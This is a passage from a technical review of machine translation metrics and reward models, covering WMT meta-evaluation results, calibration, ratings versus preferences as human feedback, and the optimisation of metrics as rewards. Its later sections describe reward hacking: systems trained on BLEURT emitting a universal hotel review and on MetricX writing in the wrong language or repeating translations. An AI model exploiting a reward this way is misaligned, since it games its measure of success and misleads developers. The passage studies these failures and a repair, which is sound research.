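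### The 2025 results

Lavie and colleagues tested 48 metrics in 2025, including twelve AI judges, which are language models prompted to score translations. The table shows results for some of these metrics, averaged over the 14 language pairs that have a reference translation. The system-level statistic is soft pairwise accuracy, and the segment-level statistic is accuracy with tie calibration.

| Metric | Method | System level | Segment level |
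|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | AI judge | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| TASER-Ref | OpenAI's o3 reasoning model, with the reference | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| Claude 4 | AI judge | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| YiSi-1 | Similarity in meaning to the words of the reference | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | Character sequences shared with the reference | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| COMET-22 | Trained on direct assessment scores | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| Sentinel-cand | Translation only | 0.572 | 0.494 |
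| Sentinel-src | Source only | 0.509 | 0.193 |

AI judges were best at ranking systems, but the best metrics at the segment level were old, simple ones that compare a translation with the reference. Lavie and colleagues call this surprising and suggest possible reasons, including harder texts, fewer and longer segments, and a wider range of languages and quality. Their choice of segments could also have contributed. They collected human scores only for the half of the inputs that systems had translated most differently, as measured by chrF, which may have favoured chrF and similar metrics.

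Ties probably explain part of the AI judges' poor result on segments. Sentinel-src gives every translation of a segment the same score, so it is right only about pairs that people tied, and its score of 0.193 means that people tied about 19% of pairs. An AI judge that gives 85 or 90 to almost everything will tie far more often, and tie calibration cannot undo that. Lavie and colleagues' statement that the sentinels ranked low, as they should, is true at the system level, but on segments Sentinel-cand scored above all twelve AI judges without receiving the source or the reference. It is unlikely to judge translations better than GPT-4.1 does. A low segment-level score in this campaign may therefore mean that a judge's scores are coarse, rather than that it ranks translations wrongly.

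The results also depend on the references and on which translation systems took part. In languages where people rated the human reference no higher than many machine translations, the system-level agreement of YiSi-1, chrF and BLEU with human judgments was about 0.15 to 0.16 lower than in languages with excellent references. Some of the translation systems had also been tuned on the metrics being tested.

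### The 2026 results

In 2026, WMT used contrastive ESA scores as the human standard and covered 21 language pairs, with eight as priorities. It also changed its segment-level statistic to Pairwise Difference Pearson, which DiIanni and Deutsch (2025) had proposed in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*. For each pair of translations of the same segment, this statistic takes the difference between the two human scores and the difference between the two metric scores. It then computes Pearson's correlation between the human differences and the metric differences, pooling the pairs from all segments. WMT apparently formed the pairs from translations that annotators had seen on the same screen.

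*Hy-MT3* (2026), from Tencent's Hunyuan team, reproduces results for the eight priority pairs and adds the team's own metric, TransRubric, which prompts a language model to check a translation against a list of criteria.

| Metric | Segment level | System level |
|---|---|---|
| TransRubric, using Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.744 | 0.920 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash with WMT's prompt | 0.736 | 0.924 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.735 | 0.920 |
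| COMET-22 | 0.610 | 0.862 |
| chrF | 0.601 | 0.890 |
| CometKiwi-22 (no reference) | 0.426 | 0.724 |

AI judges now lead at both levels, but better models are only one possible reason. WMT also changed the languages, the annotation protocol, the references and the statistic. A correlation penalizes a judge with coarse scores much less than a count of exact matches does. TransRubric's lead over a plain prompt to the same model is tiny, and it reverses at the system level.

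The Hunyuan team also compared TransRubric, using two other language models, with ten professional annotators on 651 translations between Chinese and English. Each annotator scored every translation once, and TransRubric scored each one ten times. The ten human scores for a translation had an average standard deviation of 15.6 points, compared with 3.3 for the ten automatic scores. This makes the metric look more reliable than it is, because running one program ten times is more like one annotator repeating the work than ten annotators each doing it once. It is more informative to compare both with an expert-revised average of the human scores. TransRubric ordered 59.9% of pairs the same way as that average, while the annotators agreed with it on 54.7% of pairs on average and the best annotator on 61.3%. Agreement with a single annotator is therefore a weak test of a metric on close pairs.

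### Calibration

A metric can put every pair of translations in the right order and still give misleading scores. Suppose that its score depends on the true quality $q(x,y)$ of translation $y$ of source $x$ like this:

$$m(x,y)=a_x\,q(x,y)+b_x$$

As long as $a_x$ is positive, the metric orders all translations of $x$ correctly. But the slope $a_x$ and the offset $b_x$ may differ between sources. Such a metric is poorly calibrated, because the same score, or the same gap between scores, means different things for different inputs.

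Suppose the slope is 1 for contracts and 10 for tweets. Correcting a mistake that lowers quality by two points then raises the reward by 2 points for a contract and 20 for a tweet. A training algorithm that uses the raw gaps will learn mostly from tweets. If a developer builds a preference dataset by keeping only pairs whose rewards differ by at least 5 points, the contract pair will be discarded. Some algorithms divide rewards by their spread within each input, which removes differences in slope but can make a trivial gap count as much as a serious one.

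Kendall's tau and pairwise accuracy within segments can't detect offsets or slopes that vary between inputs. For example, RankedCOMET, one of the 2025 entries, replaced COMET-22's scores with their ranks within each language pair. This changed the size of the gaps between scores but not their order, so its segment-level accuracy was the same as COMET-22's, at 0.539. Pairwise Difference Pearson does penalise varying slopes, because it pools gaps from all segments, but offsets still cancel out, as they do in preference data.

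A fixed cut-off is sensitive to both slopes and offsets. Lavie and colleagues tested whether metrics could identify catastrophic translations, which annotators had given fewer than 10 points out of 100. They used the F1 score, which is high only if a metric finds most of the catastrophic translations and raises few false alarms. In English–Serbian, where some systems wrote in the Latin instead of the Cyrillic script, a second annotator reached 86%, GPT-4.1 74%, COMET-22 42% and chrF 17%, although chrF had been among the best metrics for ordering translations. The organisers chose the best cut-off for each metric and language after seeing the human scores, so a cut-off chosen in advance could not have done better. In 2026, WMT added a task in which metrics must label segments as error-free or not, and participants choose the cut-off before they know the human scores.

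Calibration also differs between languages and between judges. In *XQ-MEval* (2026), nine metrics showed a scoring bias between languages when tested on artificial translations of controlled quality. Lavie and colleagues estimated how far apart two systems' average scores must be for an 80% chance that people would find a significant difference in the same direction. The required gap was 6.1 points for GPT-4.1, 3.7 for Claude 4 and 1.9 for DeepSeek-V3, although all three had the same prompt. A developer who replaces one AI judge with another therefore can't keep the old threshold.

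Metrics trained on preferences need extra care because the training loss does not fix the scale of the scores. When Tan and Monz trained ReMedy with the Bradley-Terry loss, its scores kept growing. They added a penalty for scores outside the range from −3 to 3, then converted the scores to a range from 0 to 1, choosing the conversion that spread them most evenly. This last step, which they call calibration, stops good translations from all scoring close to 1. But it applies the same conversion to every input, so it cannot correct slopes or offsets that vary between inputs.

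### Reward model benchmarks

Developers of language models test reward models in much the same way. RewardBench (Lambert and others, 2024) consists of prompts with one chosen and one rejected answer. A reward model's result is the share of pairs in which it scores the chosen answer higher. In most of RewardBench 2 (2025), the model has to pick the best of four answers.

Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that reward models and metrics do the same job and that the two research fields are repeating each other's mistakes. Gehrmann took up to 300 papers per field for each year from 2021 to 2025 and looked for keywords in the papers they cited. Fewer than 10% of citations went from one field to the other, while almost 40% of the citations in reward model papers went to other work on rewards or reinforcement learning. Keywords such as "policy" identify a field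 only crudely, but publication venues show a similar split, with reward model papers mainly citing machine learning conferences and metrics papers citing a broader mix.

Gehrmann also tested an old translation metric on RewardBench-M, a multilingual reward model benchmark. The benchmark includes pairs of translations with similar human scores. Its creators had concluded that these hard pairs called for more sophisticated methods, but they had not tried a translation metric. Gehrmann compared CometKiwi, a 2022 quality estimation model with 550 million parameters, with the two best language models from the original study.

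| Direction | CometKiwi | GPT-4o | Aya Expanse 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| German–English | 59% | 71% | 62% |
| English–German | 68% | 61% | 69% |
| Chinese–English | 59% | 77% | 76% |
| English–Chinese | 86% | 80% | 79% |

CometKiwi was clearly the best for translations into Chinese and a point behind the best for those into German. It came last for both directions into English, by 18 points in one case, and averaged 68%, compared with 72% for both GPT-4o and Aya. Gehrmann concludes that the sophisticated methods already exist. These results justify only a weaker claim, that a small specialised metric can compete with much larger models on some languages and that the benchmark should have included one.

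A second experiment used human judgments of whether each of 7,793 summaries was supported by its source article. A model trained on similar judgments had a correlation of 0.59 with them, and no prompted language model exceeded 0.50. The prompted models GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with each other 89% of the time, more often than human annotators did (73%). Using one AI judge to confirm another would therefore have given false reassurance.

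Gehrmann's most useful criticism for reward design concerns calibration. Picking the best answer to a prompt depends only on the order of the scores, so a reward model can do well on these benchmarks even if the slope and offset of its scores vary wildly between prompts. Gehrmann slightly overstates the problem in saying that RewardBench 2 ignores calibration, because one of its categories uses questions with several correct answers and tests whether the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the gaps among correct ones. But this test only compares answers to the same prompt, so it cannot detect offsets that differ between prompts.

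### Do benchmark scores predict the results of training?

A metric's agreement with human judgments predicts its value as a reward less well than one might expect. Gehrmann cites three studies, from 2024 and 2025, that found little correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of the language model trained with it. Possible reasons are that the benchmarks cover too few tasks, miss calibration faults, or contain answers unlike those the language model produces during training. Gehrmann also cites Evan Frick and co-authors, who found in 2025 that pessimistic scores, which emphasise where a reward model does worst, predicted the results of training better than average scores did. This makes sense if optimisation tends to find a reward model's weak spots, which a high average can hide.

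There is less evidence for translation metrics. Tan and Monz report that replacing XCOMET, a large metric in the COMET family, with ReMedy as the reward consistently improved the trained translation system. ReMedy had also agreed better with human judgments, so the result fits the idea that meta-evaluation identifies better rewards. But it compares only two metrics, which also differ in their training data and type of loss function. Finding out which agreement statistic best predicts a useful reward would require training translation systems with many metrics and having people judge the resulting translations.

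## Which kind of human feedback trained a better translation system?

As with metrics, human judges may agree closely without producing a better reward. The only way to find out which kind of feedback works better is to collect both ratings and preferences, train a system on each, and compare the results. Kreutzer and colleagues did this in 2018 with their students' judgments. They were especially interested in reliability because translation systems had learned from simulated ratings but not real ones.

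### Simulated raters and eBay customers

Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, trained German–English and Chinese–English systems on simulated human ratings. They treated each translated sentence's BLEU score as its true quality, then distorted it to imitate human raters by rounding it to a few levels, adding random noise, or making every rating harsher or more generous. To set the amount of noise, they used 7,200 translations that several crowd workers had rated from 0 to 100. A translation with an average of 50 could easily get a 20 from one worker and an 80 from another.

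Rounding did little harm. With six or more levels, the systems improved as much as with exact scores, and with only two levels they still gained at least one point. Harshness and generosity also mattered little unless they were extreme. Noise did the most damage, cutting the improvement by about 30% when it matched the level of the crowd workers. Nguyen and colleagues described their method as robust, but Kreutzer and two co-authors later cited the same experiment as evidence that translation systems handle human-level noise badly. The simulated feedback was also easier to learn from than real feedback, because its errors were independent, whereas real raters can share a bias.

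Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018), in *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, used 148,000 real ratings of 69,412 translated product titles from eBay. Customers on the Spanish site could see the English original of a title and give the translation one to five stars. Learning directly from these ratings changed the system's BLEU score from 28.4 to 28.2, and the score was also 28.2 when the researchers shuffled the ratings at random among the titles.

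The customers' star ratings do not seem to have measured translation quality. Three bilingual annotators re-rated 1,000 titles, and their average ratings had practically no correlation with the customers' (−0.05). Customers gave the title for a mix of bean seeds one star, while the annotators gave it 4.7 on average. The researchers suggest that customers may have been reacting to the picture, the product or the purchase. But the titles were also hard to rate, since even the annotators, who had detailed instructions, hardly agreed with each other (kappa 0.12).

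Training a reward model on the star ratings led to reward hacking. The translation system's predicted reward rose, but its BLEU score did not improve, and its TER rose from 57.6 to 64.3, so its translations needed more editing. The reward model had overrated translations with serious errors.

Feedback that customers gave without being asked worked better. When a customer searched in Spanish and clicked on a translated title, the system received a reward for title words that matched the search. This brought BLEU to 34.5, although imitating all the logged translations, with no feedback, had already reached 34.4. The benefit was clearer in the titles' overlap with customers' searches, which rose from 63% to 68%.

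The same algorithm raised BLEU to 30.2 when it learned from simulated ratings of product titles, which suggests that the customers' star ratings failed because they were unreliable. Nobody asked the customers to compare translations, so this failure isn't evidence that preferences would have worked.

### Equal agreement before filtering

For the student experiment, Kreutzer and colleagues translated German TED talks into English with two systems, one of them adapted to TED talks. They selected 400 pairs of translations that were similar in length but differed greatly in how closely they matched the reference translation. Fourteen students compared the pairs, and sixteen rated the 800 translations one at a time on a 5-point scale. A quarter of the items appeared twice.

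The table shows Krippendorff's alpha at each stage of the analysis:

| Judgments | Between judges | Within one judge (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings, raw | 0.231 | 0.401 |
| Ratings, standardised | 0.282 | 0.401 |
| Ratings, standardised, 8 of 16 judges | 0.506 | 0.553 |
| Ratings, standardised, disputed items removed | 0.324 | 0.385 |
| Preferences, raw | 0.239 | 0.509 |
| Preferences, 5 of 14 judges | 0.391 | 0.726 |
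| Preferences, disputed items removed | 0.352 | 0.572 |

The raw ratings and preferences were equally reliable. Standardising the ratings made them slightly more reliable than the preferences, but the difference was not statistically significant. Students who compared translations were more consistent with themselves than students who rated them, although this difference could also be due to chance (p = 0.16). They also found their task slightly easier, giving it 5.7 on a scale where 10 meant "very easy", compared with 4.8 from the students who rated.

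The figures that Kreutzer and co-authors quoted later, 0.51 for ratings and 0.39 for preferences, include only judges whose self-consistency met a cut-off of 0.49 for ratings or 0.66 for preferences. Half of the rating judges and about a third of the preference judges met it, so the comparison can't show that ratings are generally more reliable. When the researchers instead kept all the judges and removed the most disputed items, preferences scored slightly higher.

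The five remaining judges of pairs agreed with themselves much more than with each other (0.73 against 0.39). For the eight remaining raters, the two figures were close (0.55 and 0.51). With so few people, this only weakly suggests that the judges of pairs had stable but differing tastes, as Bojar and colleagues had concluded about WMT's judges. One pair of translations differed mainly in "has to wait for all of this" versus "must wait for all this", with similar changes later in the sentence. Every student preferred one of the two, and they split about eight to six.

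### Which judgments produced the better reward model?

Kreutzer and colleagues then trained reward models with the same network design, using squared error for the ratings and the Bradley-Terry loss for the preferences. They also trained both kinds on judgments simulated from sentence-level BLEU scores. To test the models, they used them to score 1,314 new translations, then used Spearman's correlation to compare how the scores and TER ranked those translations. A lower TER is better, so a good reward model's scores should have a strongly negative correlation with TER.

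| Training judgments | Ratings | Preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated | −0.257 | −0.131 |
| Students | −0.219 | −0.131 |
| Most consistent students | −0.234 | −0.126 |

All the correlations are weak, but those for ratings are clearly stronger. Kreutzer and colleagues concluded that ratings are more useful for estimating translation quality.

However, the test favoured ratings because it ranked translations of different sentences together. A reward model could do well just by recognising hard sentences, as a sentinel metric that sees only the source sentence can. Ratings contain information about sentence difficulty that preferences lack. If the test had compared only translations of the same sentence, the gap might have been smaller.

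Most of the training data also came from sources other than the students. To keep the reward models from memorising a few hundred judgments, the researchers added 90,000 other translations with sentence-level BLEU scores and drew 80% of the training batches from them. They did not report results for a reward model trained only on this extra data, so readers cannot tell how much the students' judgments contributed.

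The way the researchers simulated preferences may have put the Bradley-Terry model at a further disadvantage. They turned two BLEU scores, $b_1$ and $b_2$, each between 0 and 1, into a probability of preferring the first translation:

$$Q=\frac{e^{b_1}}{e^{b_1}+e^{b_2}}$$

A translation scoring 0.5 beats one scoring 0.3 only 55% of the time, and even a perfect translation beats a worthless one only 73% of the time. Kreutzer and colleagues suspected that these simulated preferences were less expressive than the votes of several people.

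### From reward models to translation systems

In the last step, the researchers used the reward models to train a translation system that had learned from general text and had not yet been adapted to TED talks. They measured the result with BLEU, which scores translations from 0 to 100. BLEU calculates what share of the one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences in the output also appear in the reference, combines the four shares, and lowers the score if the output is too short. The system scored 27.0 before this training.

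| Judgments behind the reward model | Ratings | Preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 28.2 | 27.8 |
| Students | 28.1 | 27.8 |
| Most consistent students | 28.1 | Not reported |

The results are averages over three training runs. Both kinds of feedback improved the system, with preferences producing almost three quarters as much gain as ratings. Ratings also did slightly better on two other metrics.

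Using a reward model helped more than learning directly from the students' 800 average ratings, which raised BLEU only to 27.5. Systems trained with either reward model still scored far below the 32.5 reached with better feedback, an unlimited supply of simulated ratings computed directly from the references.

The simulated results make it unlikely that ratings worked better because the students were better at rating than at comparing. In the simulation, the ratings and preferences came from the same BLEU scores and contained no human error, yet ratings still led by 0.4 points, compared with 0.3 for the students. Much of the advantage therefore probably came from the loss function and the information that preferences leave out.

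### Did reliability matter?

Kreutzer and colleagues argued that reliable feedback leads to a better reward model, which leads to a better translation system. Their filtering experiment gives little support for this, because dropping half the raters increased agreement from 0.28 to 0.51 but BLEU stayed at 28.1.

A likely reason is that the reward model learned from averages over many raters, which were already reliable. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates the reliability of an average of $k$ judges from the reliability of one:

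$$R_k=\frac{k\alpha}{1+(k-1)\alpha}$$

Using Krippendorff's alpha as a rough measure of one judge's reliability gives these values:

| Judgments | Judges | Alpha | Reliability of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standardised ratings | 16 | 0.28 | 0.86 |
| Standardised ratings | 8 | 0.51 | 0.89 |
| Preferences | 14 | 0.24 | 0.81 |
| Preferences | 5 | 0.39 | 0.76 |

Filtering hardly improved the average ratings, and it made the pooled preferences less reliable because losing nine judges outweighed the better agreement among the remaining five. This fits the reward models' correlations with TER, which became slightly stronger for ratings and slightly weaker for preferences.

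Another experiment by the group also found that feedback with lower agreement could be about as useful for training. In *Correct Me If You Can*, Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler (2020) asked ten people, mostly translation students, to correct some English–German translations and only mark the wrong words in others. People agreed more on how much of each sentence to correct (alpha = 0.54) than on how much to mark (alpha = 0.20). Training on either kind of feedback raised BLEU from 23.9 to 24.6. Three bilingual raters judged 65% of the translations at least as good as the original system's after training on corrections, and 64% after training on markings. Corrections took about five times as long to make as markings.

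So low agreement did not prevent learning in this case. People can mark different words that are all wrong, and the system still learns something from each marking. The eBay stars failed for a different reason. They seem to have had little to do with translation quality.

### How far do the results generalise?

Ratings beat preferences by only 0.3 BLEU points. *Navigating the Metrics Maze* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) compared differences in metric scores with human judgments for 6,530 pairs of translation systems. It estimated that people are equally likely to prefer either system when one leads by 0.27 BLEU points, and that they agree with BLEU about 65% of the time when the lead is 1.06 points. By this measure, the gain from the students' ratings was probably real, but their lead over preferences may not have been.

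BLEU is more trustworthy when it compares versions of the same system, as it did here. Kocmi and colleagues found that when one version led another by two points, people agreed with the ranking about 90% of the time, compared with only about 55% for unrelated systems. The 0.3-point lead could therefore reflect a small improvement, but people did not judge the final translations.

The experiment also differed from current practice in ways that could change the result:

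- It used only 400 pairs, and the researchers suspected that the reward models, especially those trained on preferences, had overfitted such a small dataset. With many thousands of pairs, preferences might catch up.
- The researchers chose pairs that differed clearly in their match with the reference, which should have made comparing easier. Translations from a single good system are often much closer in quality.
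- Many students judged every item. A developer who buys one judgment per item gets an alpha of about 0.2 to 0.3 instead of an average with a reliability above 0.8, and cannot use the share of votes to estimate how strong a preference is.
- The networks were small recurrent ones, which process text word by word. A modern reward model starts from a large pretrained language model and already knows a great deal about good text before it sees any judgments.

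The reinforcement learning algorithm may also have suited ratings better. It subtracted a single running average of earlier rewards from each new reward, rather than a separate average for each sentence. The Bradley-Terry loss allows a reward model's scores to be too high for one sentence and too low for another, which would add noise to training. Subtracting the average reward of several translations of the same sentence would remove these differences.

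### What later researchers made of it

Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks*, reviewed the experiment and drew a stronger conclusion. They wrote that the common belief that comparing is easier than rating had "turned out to be false" for machine translation. They cited the agreement figures of 0.51 and 0.39, but not the raw figures, which were practically equal. They also attributed the 0.39 to removing disputed translations, although the original results show that it came from removing judges. Their explanation, that ratings benefit from standardisation and an absolute scale, is more convincing than the figures.

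Berger, Exel and colleagues (2024), in *Post-edits Are Preferences Too*, generalize the filtered result, citing the experiment as showing that preferences are less reliable than 5-point ratings for translation. They therefore looked for preferences that would be reliable by construction. When an editor corrects a machine translation, the correction should be better than the original, so the two form a preference pair without anyone comparing them.

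Berger and colleagues first trained a language model to imitate the corrections, then trained it to prefer them to the original translations. The second step raised its score on XCOMET-XXL, an automatic metric, from 97.0 to 97.5 for English–German and from 93.6 to 94.4 for English–Russian. Training on preferences alone reached only 72.9 for English–Russian. A preference loss can raise the probability of a correction relative to the original while leaving both unlikely, so it worked best once the model had learned to translate well. The gains from the second step show that preferences can add useful information to corrections, but Berger and colleagues did not compare preferences with ratings.

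No one appears to have directly replicated the 2018 experiment by collecting both kinds of judgment and using them to train a translation system. The closest later evidence favours the preference loss. Tan and Monz converted WMT's ratings into pairs and trained a version of ReMedy on the same pretrained network as COMET-22, which learns from the ratings by regression. This version ordered 85.8% of system pairs correctly in the 2022 data, compared with 82.8% for COMET-22, and its accuracy on individual segments was 55.4%, compared with 54.5%.

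This conflicts with the 2018 result less than it seems to. ReMedy learned from human ratings, and its loss used the size of the gap between them, so Tan and Monz tested a different way of learning from ratings, not a different way of asking judges for feedback. Their tests also compared translations of the same sentence, so they could not detect a constant added to all of that sentence's scores, which the preference loss leaves undetermined. Kreutzer and colleagues' correlation with TER did penalise such constants, so each loss did better on a test that suited it.

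In Tan and Monz's experiments, training details mattered more than the choice of loss. Adding a penalty to stop scores from growing without limit raised the average accuracy of a larger version of ReMedy from 65.9% to 72.9%. Kreutzer and colleagues did not describe a comparable penalty for their preference model, so a better implementation might have narrowed the gap they found.

Newer work combines the two signals. *Remedy-R* (2025) describes a metric that scores two translations separately and is rewarded both for ranking them as people did and for matching the human scores closely. For language models in general, *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) reports an advantage for cardinal feedback.

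## What happens when a well-validated translation metric becomes the reward?

Developers who can't afford new human judgments can use an existing translation metric as the reward. WMT has already tested the leading metrics, but only on translations produced by the competing systems. Training searches for the highest-scoring outputs, including kinds that no annotator has rated.

### Why ordinary tests miss the worst errors

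Suppose that a metric's score $m$ is the true quality $q$ plus an error $e$. Choosing outputs with a high $m$ then favours good translations, but also translations that the metric overrates. If quality and error are independent and follow normal curves, the share of any gain in score that reflects a gain in quality is

$$\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2}=\rho^2$$

where $\sigma_q$ and $\sigma_e$ are the standard deviations of quality and error, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the metric and quality. With a correlation of 0.5, selection that raises the average score by four points raises quality by only one. The metric exaggerates the improvement, but the translations do get better.

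Rare, large metric errors do more harm. Suppose that one output in 1,000 has a fault that the metric scores above any correct translation. In a test with one translation for each of 1,000 sentences, the fault would turn up about once and barely affect the metric's agreement with people. But if a developer samples 128 translations of each sentence and keeps the highest-scoring one, that translation will be faulty for about 12% of sentences. Reinforcement learning can raise this share much further, because each time the system produces the fault, training makes it more likely to recur.

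### From BLEU to BLEURT

Researchers first trained translation systems on word-overlap metrics such as BLEU. Gehrmann recounts that this led to text with the right words but poor fluency. Researchers tried to prevent this by combining the metric with the ordinary training objective, predicting the reference translation word by word.

The algorithms of the time may not have optimised the reward very effectively. In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) trained a German–English system with BLEU as the reward, and its BLEU score rose from 30.31 to 30.73. They suspected that much of this kind of gain has little to do with the reward. A system mostly samples words to which it already assigns a high probability, so training tends to make those words even more probable. In a simulation, this happened even when every word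 received the same reward. When one word received a higher reward than the rest, it became the most probable word within 100,000 steps only if it had started as the second most probable.

An algorithm that can't find rare good words probably won't find rare bad words that the metric overrates either, so the modest damage in early experiments is weak evidence that the metrics were safe to optimise.

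Metrics that compare meaning instead of words seemed to reduce reward hacking. One of them, BLEURT, is a neural network that predicts human ratings by comparing a translation with a reference. WMT tested it in 2020, and researchers tried it as a reward a year later. In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained systems on BLEURT and five other metrics in six translation directions. For English–German, the BLEURT score rose by 15% while BLEU fell to almost zero.

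The system had learned to answer many unrelated sentences with the same garbled German hotel review, which praises the hotel's location and helpful staff twice over. The two most common versions made up 1,075 of its 3,003 test translations. BLEURT scores mostly lie between 0 and 1, and the review scored highly against any reference:

| Reference | BLEURT score of the hotel review |
|---|---|
| "a" | 0.897 |
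| "123" | 0.869 |
| "May the sunshine always be with you." | 0.834 |

Yan and colleagues call such outputs universal translations. They found many similar hotel reviews in the translation system's training data, which made this kind of text easy for the system to produce, and BLEURT's high scores then reinforced it. They suggest that BLEURT had picked up the same bias from its own training data. BARTScore, a metric based on how probable a language model finds a text, also had universal translations, the most frequent of which was the word "Mallorca!" repeated many times.

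BLEURT failed in only some translation directions. When the systems translated into English, the other metrics stayed stable or rose with BLEURT, so whether a metric is safe to optimise may depend on the target language.

### Holes in quality estimation models

A metric that takes the source text as input should at least detect when a hotel review is given as the translation of an unrelated text. *Mending the Holes* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) studied two such metrics, xCOMET and MetricX, in their quality estimation mode, which is attractive for languages with few human translations. MetricX had been the leading quality estimation metric in WMT's 2024 tests.

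In one example, the task was to translate an English sentence about USA Gymnastics into Chinese. xCOMET scores go up to 100 and MetricX scores range from −25 to 0. Higher is better for both.

| Output | xCOMET | MetricX |
|---|---|---|
| A Korean translation | 97.90 | −2.36 |
| An English paraphrase of the source | 99.19 | −3.08 |
| A Chinese translation with an invented addition | 81.06 | −2.05 |
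| A Chinese translation, given twice | 89.97 | −2.91 |

The xCOMET score for the English paraphrase appears in the paper with a minus sign, which is almost certainly a misprint. MetricX scores are modelled on MQM penalties, so the scores here are what an annotator might give a translation with two or three minor errors. An annotator following the MQM rules would probably mark the Korean and English outputs as "non-translation", which carries a 25-point penalty. In another example, an English paraphrase got −0.66 from MetricX, close to a perfect score.

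Repeating the translation exploits the input format of both metrics, which can score a translation with or without a reference. When there is a reference, it follows the translation in the input, so a system that writes its translation twice supplies its own perfectly matching reference. In a preliminary experiment, a language model with half a billion parameters learned to do this in every output, although larger models did not.

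Reinforcement learning made these faults much more common. LLaMAX3-8B-Alpaca, a multilingual language model, wrote in the wrong language 7.7% of the time before this training and 92.4% of the time after it, with MetricX as the only reward.

### How WALAR repairs the reward

The researchers' method, WALAR, keeps MetricX but adds a language check and a word alignment score:

$$r(x,y)=\begin{cases}-25 & \text{if } y \text{ is in the wrong language}\\[2pt] Q(x,y)+20\,F(x,y') & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

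Here $Q$ is the MetricX score for translation $y$ of source $x$, $F$ is the word alignment score, and $y'$ is the translation with any passages in another language masked.

The alignment score targets added and missing content. A multilingual network represents each word as a vector, and a program links a source word to a word in the translation if each is a close enough match for the other. With $a$ linked pairs, $m$ words in the source and $n$ in the translation, the score is

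$$F=\frac{2a}{m+n}$$

This is an F1 score, and it is high only if most words on both sides have a partner. Suppose a ten-word sentence has a ten-word translation in which every word has a partner. Then $F$ is 1, which adds 20 points to the reward. If the system pads the translation with ten unmatched words, $F$ drops to 20/30 and adds only 13.3 points. If the system translates only half the sentence, with five matched words, $F$ is 10/15 and also adds 13.3 points. Either fault lowers the reward by 6.7 points, more than the 5 points that MQM deducts for a major error.

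The alignment score also rewards leaving words untranslated, because a word copied from the source matches itself perfectly. Language identification software often fails to detect a few foreign words in a sentence, so the researchers added a program that finds and masks them so that copied words don't raise the alignment score.

WALAR trains on source sentences alone. For each sentence, the system produces eight translations, and the algorithm standardises their rewards within that group.

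### Did the repair work?

The researchers trained the same model with different parts of the reward and tested it on 1,414 translation directions. The version of BLEU they used splits text into word pieces so that it works across many languages. xCOMET had access to a reference translation, and outputs in the wrong language got the lowest possible xCOMET score.

| Reward | Wrong language | Average length (tokens) | BLEU | xCOMET |
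|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 7.7% | 83 | 17.3 | 65.0 |
| MetricX | 92.4% | 40 | 2.4 | 0.1 |
| MetricX and language check | 4.0% | 79 | 13.0 | 71.9 |
| WALAR (all three terms) | 4.4% | 65 | 19.5 | 71.3 |

The reference translations averaged 62 tokens. The version with the language check but no alignment score still added content and scored four BLEU points below the original model. Yet it got the highest xCOMET score of all the versions, so developers who evaluated only with xCOMET would have picked a model that was still exploiting the reward.

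BLEU is not a fully independent test of WALAR either, because the researchers chose the weight of 20 by comparing BLEU scores on a validation set. Gemini 3 Flash, an AI judge that played no part in training, provides stronger evidence. The average score it gave rose from 57.3 out of 100 for the original model to 67.0 for WALAR. Outputs in the wrong language automatically got the lowest score, but their share fell by only about three percentage points, which accounts for roughly two of the 9.7 points gained.

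Native speakers also compared WALAR's translations with the original model's in two directions:

| Direction | WALAR better | Tie | Original better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azerbaijani–Portuguese | 42% | 34% | 24% |
| English–Kannada | 51% | 39% | 10% |

These comparisons support the method as a whole, at least for these two directions. They don't show how much each term contributed, because nobody judged versions with only some of the terms. WALAR helped two other language models less, raising their BLEU scores by 0.5 and 1.0 points. NLLB, a smaller system built for translation, still had a higher BLEU score, 24.3, than any of them.

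### When a metric chooses the output

A metric can distort evaluation even if it never trains the system. In minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, the system samples a set $C$ of candidate translations and uses a metric to pick the one most similar to all the others:

$$\hat{y}=\arg\max_{h\in C}\ \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{h'\in C} m(x,h,h')$$

where $m(x,h,h')$ is the metric's score for candidate $h$ with candidate $h'$ as the reference. A simpler method keeps the candidate with the best quality estimation score. The usual alternative to both is greedy decoding, which takes the most probable word at each step.

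Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to Mint*, use the term metric interference for cases where the same metric, or a related one, both shapes a system's output and evaluates it. They had a 7-billion-parameter system translate from English into Chinese, choosing among 20 candidates per sentence:

| Choice of output | BLEU | chrF | COMET-22 | BLEURT | CometKiwi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
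| Greedy | 44.5 | 43.2 | 87.2 | 72.9 | 81.2 |
| MBR with COMET-22 | 40.2 | 39.8 | 88.4 | 72.6 | 82.0 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 39.1 | 38.9 | 87.1 | 74.3 | 81.7 |

COMET-22 and BLEURT each gave their highest score to the outputs they had selected. A COMET lead of more than one point normally means that people prefer the higher-scoring system over 90% of the time, but Pombal and colleagues point out that this no longer holds once COMET has chosen the outputs. AI judges showed the same bias. Selecting outputs with Prometheus 2, a language model trained as a judge, raised its own average score from 3.54 to 4.06 but lowered the COMET and chrF scores.

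Filtering training data with a metric caused milder distortion. Each metric again gave its best score to the system trained on data filtered with that metric, but most metrics scored systems trained on filtered data higher than those trained on a random sample.

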